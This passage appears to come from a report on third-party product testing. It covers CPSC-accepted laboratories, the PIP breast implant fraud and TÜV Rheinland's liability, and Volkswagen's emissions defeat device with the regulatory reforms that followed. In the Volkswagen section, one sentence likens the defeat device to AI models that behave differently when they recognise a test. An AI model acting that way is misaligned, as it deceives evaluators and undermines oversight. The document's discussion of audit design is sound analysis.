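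There is a reasonable case for allowing such laboratories. A maker's own technicians know its products and can test early in production, and the maker bears much of the cost of a recall. Mattel, whose recalls had helped bring about the law, ran its own accepted laboratories. But the firewall blocks only some of the ways an owner can exert pressure. The owner still sets the laboratory's budget and can close it, and a technician who hopes for promotion may favour the maker without being told to. Under the American statute, such a laboratory counts as a third party because of its procedures, but under ISO/IEC 17000 it would not, because it is under the maker's authority.

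Makers have duties too, whichever kind of laboratory they use. Under CPSC's *16 CFR Part 1107*, a maker must train the relevant staff to avoid undue influence, have them sign a statement that they received the training, and report any attempt to influence a result. The rule also restricts shopping around for a pass. If any sample fails, the maker must investigate and correct the cause before certifying the product, even if other samples passed. This restriction depends heavily on the maker's honesty, since the laboratory has no routine duty to send failing reports to the CPSC.

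### How laboratories lose acceptance

The CPSC can withdraw its acceptance of a laboratory if a maker or government has unduly influenced the laboratory or otherwise compromised its testing, or if the laboratory has broken the applicable standards or rules. The laboratory normally receives notice and a chance to respond, but the CPSC can act immediately if it has credible evidence that someone has compromised the tests and if a noncompliant product would be imminently hazardous.

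The cases below come from the CPSC's log of removed laboratories and from an announcement by CPSC (2026).

| Laboratory | Acceptance withdrawn | Evidence or reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Bay Area Compliance Laboratories (Dongguan) | December 2023, made final April 2024 | Used another laboratory's address and emblem on about 690 reports over roughly ten years |
| Shenzhen LCS | December 2023, made final March 2024 | A Chinese authority had penalised it for false reports, among other things |
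| Shenzhen GTT | January 2026 | Falsified reports and an undisclosed move to new premises |
| Dongguan True Safety | January 2026 | Broke testing rules and did not disclose that its accreditor had suspended it |
| Fujian Berton | January 2026 | Broke testing rules and did not disclose that it had lost its accreditation |
| Shenzhen HUAK | January 2026 | Passed furniture that later failed tip-over tests; systemic failures in its procedures for infant walkers, bath seats and bassinets |
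| Zhejiang RTS | April 2026 | China's accreditor had suspended it for cause |

GAO dates the first two cases to 2022, earlier than the CPSC's log does. The CPSC cited undue influence as the ground in both, but in its log it describes false reports and a borrowed identity, without naming a manufacturer or mentioning any pressure. The rule's wording is apparently broad enough to cover a laboratory that cheats on its own initiative or simply to please customers.

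Firewalled laboratories rarely appear in these cases. In June 2025 the CPSC made one inactive until it supplied more information, but the log records no misconduct by the laboratory, which is owned by the Chinese manufacturer Jetta. The rarity of such cases is weak evidence that firewalls work. GAO describes the two laboratories removed in the first cases as independent. At the same rate, two in 606, the expected number of removals among the 37 firewalled laboratories would be about 0.1, so finding none is unsurprising.

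The CPSC relies mostly on outsiders to notice problems with laboratories. They prompted 19 of the 21 investigations it opened between 2014 and August 2025. Seventeen ended with the laboratory back on the active list. In February 2025, after an email from Amazon, the CPSC asked the Chinese accreditor about a laboratory called Dongguan BST and learned that the laboratory was no longer accredited. The statute requires an up-to-date public list of accepted laboratories, but a laboratory that closed in spring 2024 stayed active on the list for about 18 months.

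When the CPSC removed the four laboratories in January 2026, it argued that it could not rely on self-attestation in countries where workers who report misconduct have little protection. That argument also undermines the firewall, because a confidential way to report to the CPSC helps little if the technician who uses it risks retaliation. Several of the maker-owned laboratories in the log are in China.

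Better data could let the CPSC find bad laboratories without waiting for a tip. In a 2018 study, its staff found that products tested at certain laboratories had higher violation rates. But the CPSC analysed past violations only for firewalled laboratories, leaving out the independent ones, which make up 86% of the total. GAO recommended extending the analysis to all laboratories, and the CPSC agreed. Since 8 July 2026, as CPSC (2026) announced, importers have had to file certificate data electronically before products enter the country. The data include the place and date of testing, so the CPSC can now compare laboratories more easily. A high violation rate would be a reason to investigate a laboratory but not proof of bad testing, because the laboratory's customers may make riskier products.

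Certificates can mislead even when the named laboratory is honest. In 2026 the CPSC also opened an inquiry into counterfeit safety labels (*US Consumer Product Safety Commission Launches Crackdown on Fake Safety Labels*). It is examining whether the labels are part of larger schemes that involve falsified tests.

### Violations since testing began

The number of children's products that the CPSC found over its limits on toxic substances fell between fiscal years 2014 and 2024. Lead was the most common problem, with 6,238 samples over the limits during the period. Compulsory testing may have contributed to the fall, but GAO's figures cannot show that it did, because they begin after the main lead limits took effect and do not include the share of all products that violated the rules. CPSC officials told GAO they could not definitively explain the trend. Staffing changes, smaller shipments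 that sometimes held too few items to test, and remote work by inspectors during the pandemic may also have affected the count.

Inspectors also examined fewer than one in 2,000 of the shipments of children's products that entered the country in fiscal year 2024. There were about 140 million such shipments, and the CPSC carried out roughly 66,000 import examinations that year across all the consumer products it regulates. Because it targets suspicious shipments, its examinations are useful for catching violations but a poor guide to how common violations are.

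A laboratory can also follow the rules and still apply an outdated limit. The 2008 law required the CPSC to review its lead limits at least every five years and lower them if feasible. By January 2026 it had completed no reviews, and officials blamed a lack of resources.

### Small makers and low-risk materials

Small makers objected to the 2008 law almost at once. A laboratory charges about the same to test a toy whether the maker sells 50 or 100,000 of them. Tests costing a hypothetical $1,000 would add one cent to each toy in a run of 100,000 and $20 to each in a run of 50. Makers of handmade toys and clothes said such costs would put them out of business, although the scandal had started with large companies and their overseas suppliers.

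They also argued that there was no hazard for many of the tests to detect. Plain wood and undyed cotton do not contain lead anywhere near the legal limit, so testing them for it adds cost without making the product safer. This argument is strong for raw materials but weaker for finished toys, because paint, zips and metal buttons can contain lead.

The CPSC responded by postponing enforcement of much of the lead-content testing until the end of 2011. It also decided that some materials, including untreated wood and natural-fibre textiles, need no lead tests. In August 2011 Congress amended the law and exempted ordinary books and certain metal bicycle parts from third-party lead testing. Congress also created a category for small-batch makers, defined as those with annual sales of at most $1 million and at most 7,500 units of the product concerned. These makers can certify compliance with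 some rules without an outside laboratory, but their products must still meet the limits.

Congress still required small-batch makers to use third-party testing for the hazards and products it thought most dangerous, including lead paint, small parts, cribs, pacifiers and children's metal jewellery. Exempting a material that cannot contain much lead gives up almost no protection, as long as nobody has treated the material. Exempting a small batch means accepting that a few unsafe products may get through. The reasoning is that they will reach few children, although the danger to each of those children is the same as if the batch were large.

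## Medical devices in Europe: private certifiers and the PIP breast implants

In the European Union, notified bodies, most of them private, assess hip joints and breast implants before surgeons can use them. The makers choose and pay these bodies, and no public agency has to approve the devices. The best-known failure of this system involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled breast implants with an unapproved silicone gel for more than seven years while the German tester TÜV Rheinland certified it.

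### How a device gets its CE mark

EU device law sets general requirements, for example that an implant's risks must be acceptable when weighed against its benefits. European standards bodies turn these into detailed harmonised standards, such as methods for testing the strength of an implant's shell. Makers don't have to follow the standards, but the law presumes that a device that meets a standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

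The maker then works out the device's risk class. For Class I devices, which include simple items such as bandages, the maker can usually declare conformity itself. For Classes IIa, IIb and III, it signs a contract with a notified body from any member state. The notified body assesses the maker's quality system and, for the riskiest devices, a dossier describing the design. If both are satisfactory, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts up to five years. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the device and can sell it throughout the EU.

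Each member state designates and supervises the notified bodies on its own territory, an arrangement the EU has since copied for some high-risk AI systems. If one country's authority tolerates poor work by its notified bodies, patients in all the other countries bear most of the risk. A BMJ blog reported that there were more than 70 notified bodies for medical devices, and objected that doctors and patients could not see the scientific basis for a device's approval.

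### What TÜV Rheinland inspected

The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, set out the dates and audit findings in the PIP case in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. When the EU moved breast implants into Class III, PIP also had to submit its design. It sent the dossier on 25 February 2004, and TÜV approved it 19 days later. The dossier specified a gel from the American supplier NuSil.

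By then PIP had been using a different gel for more than a year. French criminal investigators dated the switch to October 2002, the month of TÜV's first renewal. The substitute was industrial-grade silicone, seven times cheaper than the medical grade, according to Medical Xpress's *Breast implant victims win payout from German safety body* (2017).

TÜV never tested the implants. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) states that the company certified PIP's quality management system, as EU law required for this type of device, and that PIP gave TÜV's auditors complete paperwork describing the approved gel. A commercial court in Toulon found that TÜV had taken no implant from the production line for analysis and had told PIP's managers in advance about its roughly yearly visits. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, counts 13 TÜV checks between 1997 and 2010, none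 of which recorded a breach.

PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only after they learned that an audit was coming, so an unannounced inspection could have found it. PIP also removed purchases of that gel from its computerised records.

But PIP did not alter its records of NuSil purchases. They showed a steep fall from 2002 and no purchases in 2004, when PIP made about 20,000 of the implants. At a plausible average of 300 grams of gel per implant, PIP would have needed six tonnes. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department during their visits from November 2004 onwards. Asking NuSil how much it had delivered would have confirmed that PIP was filling the implants with something else.

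### How the fraud came out

Doctors noticed that PIP's implants were rupturing abnormally often (Euronews, 2021). On 16 and 17 March 2010, inspectors from the French health products agency, then called AFSSAPS, visited the factory and found that many implants contained a gel other than NuSil's. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. The French health ministry eventually advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because they could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation.

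The agency had information that TÜV lacked. TÜV told the French courts that the rules did not entitle it to receive doctors' incident reports. It also cited an official French report, according to which PIP's gel implants had a rupture rate of about 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, in line with other makers' implants, and the rate rose only at the end of 2009. In May 2000 American regulators refused to authorise PIP's silicone implants, but nobody sent that decision to TÜV. TÜV had regular access to the factory but therefore saw little of the evidence that might have prompted a surprise visit.

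Estimates of the number of women affected vary widely. About 30,000 lived in France, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. Worldwide, DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) gives some 300,000, while DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015) gives more than 500,000. Implant-Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) reports that PIP sold around a million of the poor-quality implants from 2001 to 2010 and that they damaged the health of 400,000 women. A million implants would be enough for 500,000 women with two each, but PIP was not using the substitute gel in 2001, and TÜV maintains that PIP used it only in some implants.

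A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison. The criminal courts also recognised TÜV as a victim of the fraud, in a ruling that became final in 2018. No court has found that TÜV knew about the gel or took money to ignore it. We can therefore learn little about corruption from the case, but a lot about the limits of an audit that the maker can prepare for. PIP's freedom to choose its tester may still have mattered, because the law did not generally require surprise visits and a notified body that insisted on them would have been less attractive to PIP.

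### The certifier's liability

PIP could not pay its victims. Its insurer, Allianz, had capped cover at €3 million, or about €460 per victim, according to the French legal study *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*. An insurer that could lose so little had little reason to inspect, as with the £100 boiler policies in Victorian Britain. Victims and distributors instead sought compensation from TÜV, which was still solvent.

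Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using an approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the medical devices directive required. According to the EU court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a maker's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take every step necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, and left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

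This rule gives testers an incentive to look at less. An auditor who finds a discrepancy in the purchasing records has to investigate it, but can avoid that duty by never opening the records.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in TÜV's favour in June 2017, and TÜV counts more than 240 German decisions dismissing claims against it, along with dismissals in Belgium, Italy and Spain. French courts disagreed with these rulings, and for years their own rulings conflicted.

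| Date | French court | Outcome for TÜV |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable to distributors and patients |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not at fault |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 ruling quashed and the case sent to Paris |
| January 2021 | Versailles appeal court | Ruling in TÜV's favour |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Liable, in a separate group of claims |
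| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable, but only for September 2006 to April 2010 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Fault upheld in the Aix case; compensation sent to Lyon to be reconsidered |

The Toulon court based its 2013 judgment partly on the mismatch between the gel PIP had bought and the implants it had made. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* explains that the court also objected because the auditors worked for TÜV's French sister company, which was not itself a notified body. Later courts accepted the French company as a lawful subcontractor. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) reheard the original case after the 2018 ruling. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021), which heard the separate claims, accepted 13,456 and rejected 6,205 as inadmissible. It described its judgment as the first in which an appeal court held TÜV liable over PIP.

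The French and German courts were applying the same EU ruling. Much of the disagreement in France was about whether PIP's purchasing records were evidence TÜV already had or evidence it would have had to look for. TÜV argued that an auditor would have needed to pick out the NuSil orders from those for many other materials, isolate production of this type of implant, and allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders. It said nobody could expect that without a prior sign of trouble. But the auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) shows that in 2018 the Cour de cassation had already relied on the auditors' account of their checks.

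The French reasoning is more convincing for 2004. An auditor could notice without a complicated reconciliation that a factory had bought none of its main ingredient for a year, and could easily have asked whether it had a large stockpile. TÜV's objection is stronger for years when PIP still bought some NuSil gel. The French reasoning also depends on what the auditors had looked at, so a notified body that had skipped the purchasing department might have had a better defence.

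The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in May 2023 but quashed the award because its dates were inconsistent. The Aix court had held TÜV liable for implants from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), published the day of the ruling, reports that the court quashed part or all of the appeal judgments but omits that it upheld the finding of fault.

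According to Implant-Register, a court ordered TÜV in January 2024 to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, or about €16,500 each. Most of the women in the proceedings came from Great Britain. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, cite two further Cour de cassation rulings, from January and June 2024. They say the court held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made inspections that were unannounced or prompted by the facts.

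A victims' lawyer suggested that €15,000 for each of 400,000 women would come to €6 billion. Damages on this scale could in principle make a careless certificate expensive, which the insurer's capped policy did not. But the highest court upheld the finding of fault more than 18 years after the audit at which TÜV should have noticed the missing gel. A manager deciding in 2004 how hard to press a client would have had little reason to worry about a judgment in 2023. A tester that did worry about such a large claim might stop certifying implants altogether.

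### A sham hip implant

PIP deceived its notified body. In 2012 the BMJ, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested how notified bodies would treat a maker that openly described a dangerous design. Their reporters invented a large metal-on-metal hip replacement, the Changi TMH, based on a device its maker had recalled worldwide for safety reasons. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), they presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries.

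Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, describes a meeting in Seoul where reporters posing as staff of a Chinese device company discussed a licence to sell the hip in Europe. According to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*, notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic gave the design provisional approval. A representative of one notified body said the body was on the side of the manufacturer, not the patients. That body also varied its fee according to whether the device passed.

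A fee that depends on the result is the most direct financial conflict of interest a tester can have. However, the reporters never obtained a final certificate, and a closer review might have prevented the hip implant from being certified. The investigation also wasn't a survey, so the worst responses don't show how the typical notified body behaved. But the typical notified body matters less to patients than the most lenient one, because a manufacturer needs only one certificate to sell across the EU.

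### Surprise visits and stricter rules for notified bodies

The European Commission acted on both problems in 2013. It recommended that notified bodies visit makers unannounced at least once every three years, test samples, and compare the quantities of approved raw material and finished products. It also introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states join the national authority when it examines a notified body. Joint assessments give the countries that rely on a certificate some say over the body that issues it.

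The Medical Device Regulation followed in 2017. *Voici le nouveau cadre juridique pour les dispositifs médicaux* (Wery, 2017) presents it as the product of five years of work and a response to the breast implant scandal. The Regulation turned much of the 2013 advice into law. A notified body must now visit unannounced at least once every five years, in addition to its yearly audits, and must keep the schedule secret from the maker. It must also test devices or samples from the production process.

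For Class III devices, the notified body must test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the number of devices made. TÜV had argued that this comparison was beyond its duties. Surprise visits are less frequent than the Commission recommended in 2013, but at least one would still take place during a fraud as long as PIP's.

The Regulation also sets rules for how notified bodies operate. Managers' and assessors' pay may not depend on the results of assessments, and a notified body may not advise makers on the devices it assesses. It must employ enough staff with clinical expertise to question a maker's evidence, and it may not let subcontractors make its final decisions. As a general rule, a lead auditor may not attend audits of the same maker for more than three years in a row.

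This rotation applies only to the auditor, and the maker can keep the same notified body indefinitely. A new lead auditor may notice problems that a predecessor had come to accept, but still works for a notified body that could lose the maker's contract.

Other provisions make it harder for makers to shop around. A maker may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose earlier refusals and any application it withdrew before a decision. If one notified body rejected the sham hip, the next would know about the rejection as long as the maker disclosed it or the first body reported it. Notified bodies must also publish their standard fees.

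None of this lets patients see the evidence behind most devices' certificates. Prescrire, an independent French medical journal, argues that courts have an essential role in holding makers and notified bodies to account. It reports that patients and victims also want judgments that favour disclosure of the clinical data these firms hold.

### Fewer testers and a longer queue

The stricter rules reduced the number of testers. Europe had almost 80 notified bodies for medical devices in 2012 and about 60 five years later, after joint assessments had led some to give up work or lose their designation. All of them then had to apply again under the 2017 Regulation. When it took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only about 20 had qualified. Part of the decline was due to Brexit, which removed the British notified bodies, which had been among the largest. The number has since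 risen to about 50.

Demand grew at the same time, because the Regulation put more products, including much medical software, into classes that need a notified body and required makers of existing devices to obtain new certificates. By October 2022 notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates under the Regulation, according to the European Commission. Nearly 23,000 certificates from the old system were due to expire, most of them by May 2024. The Commission expected notified bodies to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by then.

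In March 2023 the EU therefore extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. In the meantime, makers had to apply for a new certificate, and their devices could not pose an unacceptable risk. The extension prevented shortages in hospitals, but it also kept many devices on sale under certificates from the system that had approved PIP's implants.

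A shortage of notified bodies has mixed effects on their independence. A notified body with a long waiting list stands to lose less income by refusing a certificate, because it can replace a client that leaves, and the client will struggle to find another notified body quickly. But the shortage also protects bad notified bodies, because a regulator will hesitate to suspend one if its clients have nowhere else to go.

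### The makers' complaint

Makers say that certification now takes too long and costs too much, and that small firms and makers of rarely used devices suffer most. As with toy tests, the fee is hardest to recover on products that sell in small numbers. If the fee leads a maker to withdraw a catheter for newborns with heart defects, surgeons may have to use something less suitable. This harm is harder to see than a ruptured implant because no regulator counts the patients who went without a device.

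The safety case is also strong, but it supports some rules better than others. PIP's fraud was in production, so more clinical data on the NuSil gel would not have exposed it. A surprise visit or a check of the purchasing records probably would have, and either costs far less than a clinical study. The sham hip is better evidence for the Regulation's demanding rules on clinical data and staff expertise, because its documents described a dangerous design. Neither case shows that a device with a long record of safe use needs to be reassessed as if it were new, and those reassessments caused much of the backlog.

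In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the Regulation that would remove the fixed five-year limit on certificates and replace full renewals with periodic reviews based on risk. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. For established devices with few reported problems, the change could save testers time with little loss of safety. Cutting surprise visits, however, would be a poor way to save time. If notified bodies made them only after evidence of a problem emerged, the position would again be close to the one in *Schmitt*, and a maker that concealed its fraud well would have little reason to expect a visit.

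## Car emissions: a product that recognised the test

PIP's staff hid their unapproved gel when they knew that an auditor was coming. Volkswagen automated this kind of concealment by equipping about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test, ran the pollution controls fully during the test, and cut them back on the road. There, the cars emitted excess nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form when an engine burns fuel in air and include a gas that harms health.

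### Approval in one country, sale in all of them

A new car model needs official permission, called type approval, before it can be sold. A national authority grants this after tests on a sample, and approval from one EU country is valid in all the others. Testers called "technical services" examine the car. The authority designates them, and may designate itself as one.

After the scandal, the European Parliament held an inquiry into this system. Gieseke and Gerbrandy (2017), in *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector*, found that carmakers could in principle pick whichever of the 28 national authorities read the rules most flexibly and charged the least. Witnesses said carmakers also cared about speed, language and specialist knowledge, and often chose an authority for geographical or historical reasons. But an authority had little to gain from being strict,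 because it lost the fee if it turned a car away, and the rules did not clearly stop the carmaker from trying another country.

The maker usually chose and paid the technical service as well. The authority could object to the choice but seldom did. Some technical services had carmakers as part-owners, and others sold makers advice on how to pass. Many tests took place in the maker's own laboratory while the technical service watched. Formal refusals were very rare, because a maker that expected one would withdraw its application first. Authorities and technical services denied that the fees compromised them, and the European Commission told the inquiry that it had no concrete evidence of conflicts of interest.

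The test was a fixed routine called the New European Driving Cycle. A car ran on rollers for 20 minutes at a set temperature, covering 11 km at an average of 34 km/h. Makers could run it as often as they liked before inviting the technical service to the final test, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). Some also prepared the car for the test, for example by adjusting the brakes or disconnecting the alternator.

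### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers test their own cars, with no outside tester present, and send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency repeats about 15% of the tests, choosing some at random and others by risk. It also tests cars from the production line and cars borrowed from private owners. Carmakers pay fees for this work, but the money goes to the Treasury, and Congress funds the agency separately. Steamboat owners' fees also went to the Treasury after 1852.

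The first test is therefore less independent than in Europe, but the regulator checks it more. German environmental groups later proposed a similar arrangement for Europe, in which carmakers would declare their own results and an authority with no part in approvals would test cars on the road.

These checks still missed Volkswagen's software in cars from model years 2009 to 2015. Back-checks could not expose it, because the cars did pass the official test.

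### How the software detected a test

EU law defines a defeat device as a design element that senses conditions such as temperature or speed to change how the emission controls work, making them less effective in normal driving. The law bans these devices, with exceptions for purposes such as protecting the engine from damage.

Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. These readings reveal a test because the official cycle prescribes the speed at every moment, and a driver on rollers has no reason to steer. When the readings matched the cycle, the software used a second set of engine settings. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean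 Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen told regulators it meant these settings to run only during certification tests.

The cars had working pollution controls, but running them fully has drawbacks. One type traps NOx and needs regular bursts of extra fuel to clear it. Another sprays a urea solution into the exhaust from a tank that the driver has to refill. Gieseke and Gerbrandy list lower fuel consumption, drivers' convenience and cheaper parts among the reasons carmakers in general weakened their controls outside the test.

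### Measurements on the road

The discovery began with an attempt to show that diesel cars could be clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, knew that diesel cars in Europe emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. According to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers the ICCT hired at West Virginia University, the ICCT hoped that cars sold under the stricter American limits would show EU legislators that low emissions were feasible. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recall that the university proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

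*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three diesel cars. In spring 2013 the researchers fitted the cars with portable instruments that sampled the exhaust, then drove them on five Californian routes, which included motorways, city streets and mountain roads. The California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, also ran two of the cars through the official American test cycle in its laboratory.

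| Car | NOx control | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | Trap | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | Urea | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C (another maker) | Urea | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly rural roads |

The road tests began with warm engines, which should have helped the cars, since cold starts usually produce more NOx. Car B also made a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but fell below the limit on flat stretches at a steady speed, so its equipment could control NOx outside the laboratory. Car C was a useful comparison because it mostly met the limit on the same routes.

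Thompson and colleagues warned that three cars could not support general conclusions. They did not name the makers or accuse anyone of cheating. After the scandal broke, WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens.

### From a discrepancy to an admission

The measurements could not show why the cars emitted so much, but the regulators, unlike the university, had the power to make Volkswagen explain. In December 2014 Volkswagen began a voluntary recall that was supposed to fix the problem. California's regulators retested the cars in the laboratory and on the road and found little improvement, according to the EPA's violation notice, and none of Volkswagen's technical explanations fitted the results. The EPA and the California regulators then made clear that they would not certify Volkswagen's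 2016 diesel models until it explained the emissions.

Volkswagen's engineers admitted the defeat device to the California regulator on 3 September 2015, almost sixteen months after the university submitted its report. The EPA published its accusation on 18 September. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the cars' NOx emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen probably confessed because it risked losing the next year's sales, which the agencies could block without first proving that it had cheated.

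### What a more independent tester could have caught

The cars passed at the Californian laboratory because it ran the standard cycle, even though it belonged to a public regulator that did not need Volkswagen's business. A European technical service would also have passed them on its own standard cycle, even if it had been assigned at random and paid from a common fund. Access to the software would probably not have solved the problem either. Experts told the European inquiry that engine software is too complex for testers to find a defeat device by searching the code. AI evaluators face a related difficulty with models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

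Before September 2015, no EU authority or technical service used any test except the standard cycle for type approval. Testing a car at a different temperature, or for longer than 20 minutes, might not have proved that it had a defeat device, but it could have given the authority a reason to investigate. Independence could have made testers more willing to run such tests. The French technical service UTAC told the inquiry that running extra tests on its own initiative would cost money and could damage its relationships with carmakers.

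Even so, someone has to act on what an independent tester finds. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had no carmakers as clients, and by 2011 it had reported large differences between laboratory and road emissions. A 2013 report from the Centre discussed possible defeat devices, and Commission officials called its findings on one car "a clear case of hard cycle beating". The Commission neither investigated further nor asked national authorities to do so. The ICCT (2014) then published road measurements of 15 diesel cars. Most of the organisations that supplied its European data sat on the Commission's working group for road tests.

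Officials generally blamed the unrealistic test cycle and makers' tuning of cars to fit it, and did not suspect illegal software. They were partly right. Several makers weakened the emission controls when the temperature was outside a range close to the test's, or when the car had run for about as long as the test lasted. When the French government tested 52 cars outside the laboratory, only four met their limits. The inquiry concluded that most diesel cars seemed to use such a strategy, though it is harder to say whether each one was illegal.

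### Road tests and checks on cars in use

Since September 2017, new models have also had to pass a test on public roads, during which portable instruments measure their emissions. The trip includes urban, rural and motorway driving, and the car must meet the NOx limit both over the whole trip and over the urban part. Traffic and weather vary, so software cannot match the trip to a fixed schedule.

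The Commission first proposed a road limit of 128 mg/km for diesel cars, compared with the laboratory limit of 80. Member states agreed on 168, falling to about 114 for all new cars from 2021. Part of the margin allows for the lower accuracy of portable instruments, but Gieseke and Gerbrandy found no technical justification for the rest. Industry experts made up more than half of the working group that developed the test.

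A maker can still design a car around the road test, which excludes very aggressive driving and temperatures below −7 °C. Witnesses told the inquiry that software might detect the test instruments from a change in exhaust pressure or an open boot. In 2017 the Commission therefore advised authorities to vary the standard conditions unpredictably. Makers must also declare every strategy that changes how the emission controls work. An undeclared strategy is a breach in itself, so an authority does not have to prove what the strategy was for.

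Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, changed who checks cars and testers after approval. The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls, and suspend or withdraw national approvals. It can also fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle if no member state has already done so. Authorities from two other countries may review how an authority supervises its testers, known as technical services, unless a national accreditor already assesses those testers.

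An authority that approves cars must also test some of them once they are in use, under separate rules on road tests. It may be reluctant to find its own mistakes, so Regulation 2018/858 also requires market surveillance by officials whose work is strictly separate from approval. They must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered, but only a fifth of these tests need to cover emissions. For the Netherlands, the European Court of Auditors calculated a minimum of three emissions tests a year. With so few tests, officials are unlikely to catch a defeat device unless they choose suspicious models. The Joint Research Centre's plan to test 40 to 50 models a year matters more, since it is similar in scale to the EPA's testing, which averaged about 40 a year between 2009 and 2013.

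The Regulation also lets recognised outside groups test cars, as the ICCT had done. A set of portable instruments can cost about €80,000, more than the whole award for the West Virginia study. Roadside sensors are cheaper and less accurate, but usually good enough to pick out the worst cars for a full test.

### The fee reform that failed

In January 2016 the Commission had also proposed that each member state collect fees from makers to cover the cost of type-approval tests, so that the technical services running the tests would no longer bill makers directly. EUbusiness' *Dieselgate* (2017) reported that a European Parliament committee voted in February 2017 for a version in which states would cover the cost from their budgets or through fees on makers. In Greens/EFA's *A step in the right direction*, the negotiator Pascal Durand responded to Parliament's vote by saying the changes would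 help break a "cosy relationship" between authorities, makers and testers.

The clause was dropped during negotiations with national governments. The final Regulation has stricter rules for designating and auditing technical services, but manufacturers can still choose a service and pay it directly.

This reform would not have exposed Volkswagen's software by itself. It would have removed UTAC's reason to avoid extra tests, at least if the state had also paid for them. The authorities' dependence on fees would have needed a separate remedy, because a country that collected them would still have gained from attracting carmakers.

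### Emissions after the reforms

NOx emissions from new diesel cars fell substantially. Cars built to the standard that became mandatory for all new cars in 2011 emitted about 800 mg/km on the road on average, and the first cars built to the next standard emitted about 450. By November 2018, 463 diesel models on the German market had passed the road test, which meant emitting no more than 168 mg/km during it. The European Court of Auditors attributes the improvement mainly to better exhaust treatment, without which cars could not pass. These figures compare averages in ordinary driving with results from an official test, so they may exaggerate the fall. They also can't show how much of the fall came from the threat of later checks, most of which had not yet begun.

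Repairs to older cars achieved much less. Makers had recalled more than 10 million vehicles in the EU by 2018, mostly for software updates. Austrian, German and Swiss motoring clubs tested nine recalled cars in a laboratory simulation of motorway driving and found that NOx emissions had fallen by an average of 25% but were still around 590 mg/km. American regulators made Volkswagen refit most of the affected cars or take them off the road, and the EPA tested the refits.

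### Penalties and the meaning of a defeat device

In the United States, Volkswagen agreed to a $1.45 billion civil penalty and a $2.8 billion criminal fine, and to pay almost $5 billion more for reducing pollution and promoting electric vehicles. By early 2019 no EU member state had penalised a carmaker for breaking the type-approval rules, though some had used other laws. Volkswagen paid €1 billion to the German state of Lower Saxony, but the Dutch consumer authority fined it only €450,000, the legal maximum.

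Criminal cases against individuals continue. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud, a verdict they could appeal. A fifth criminal trial, with six defendants, opened there on 24 November 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre* (2026).

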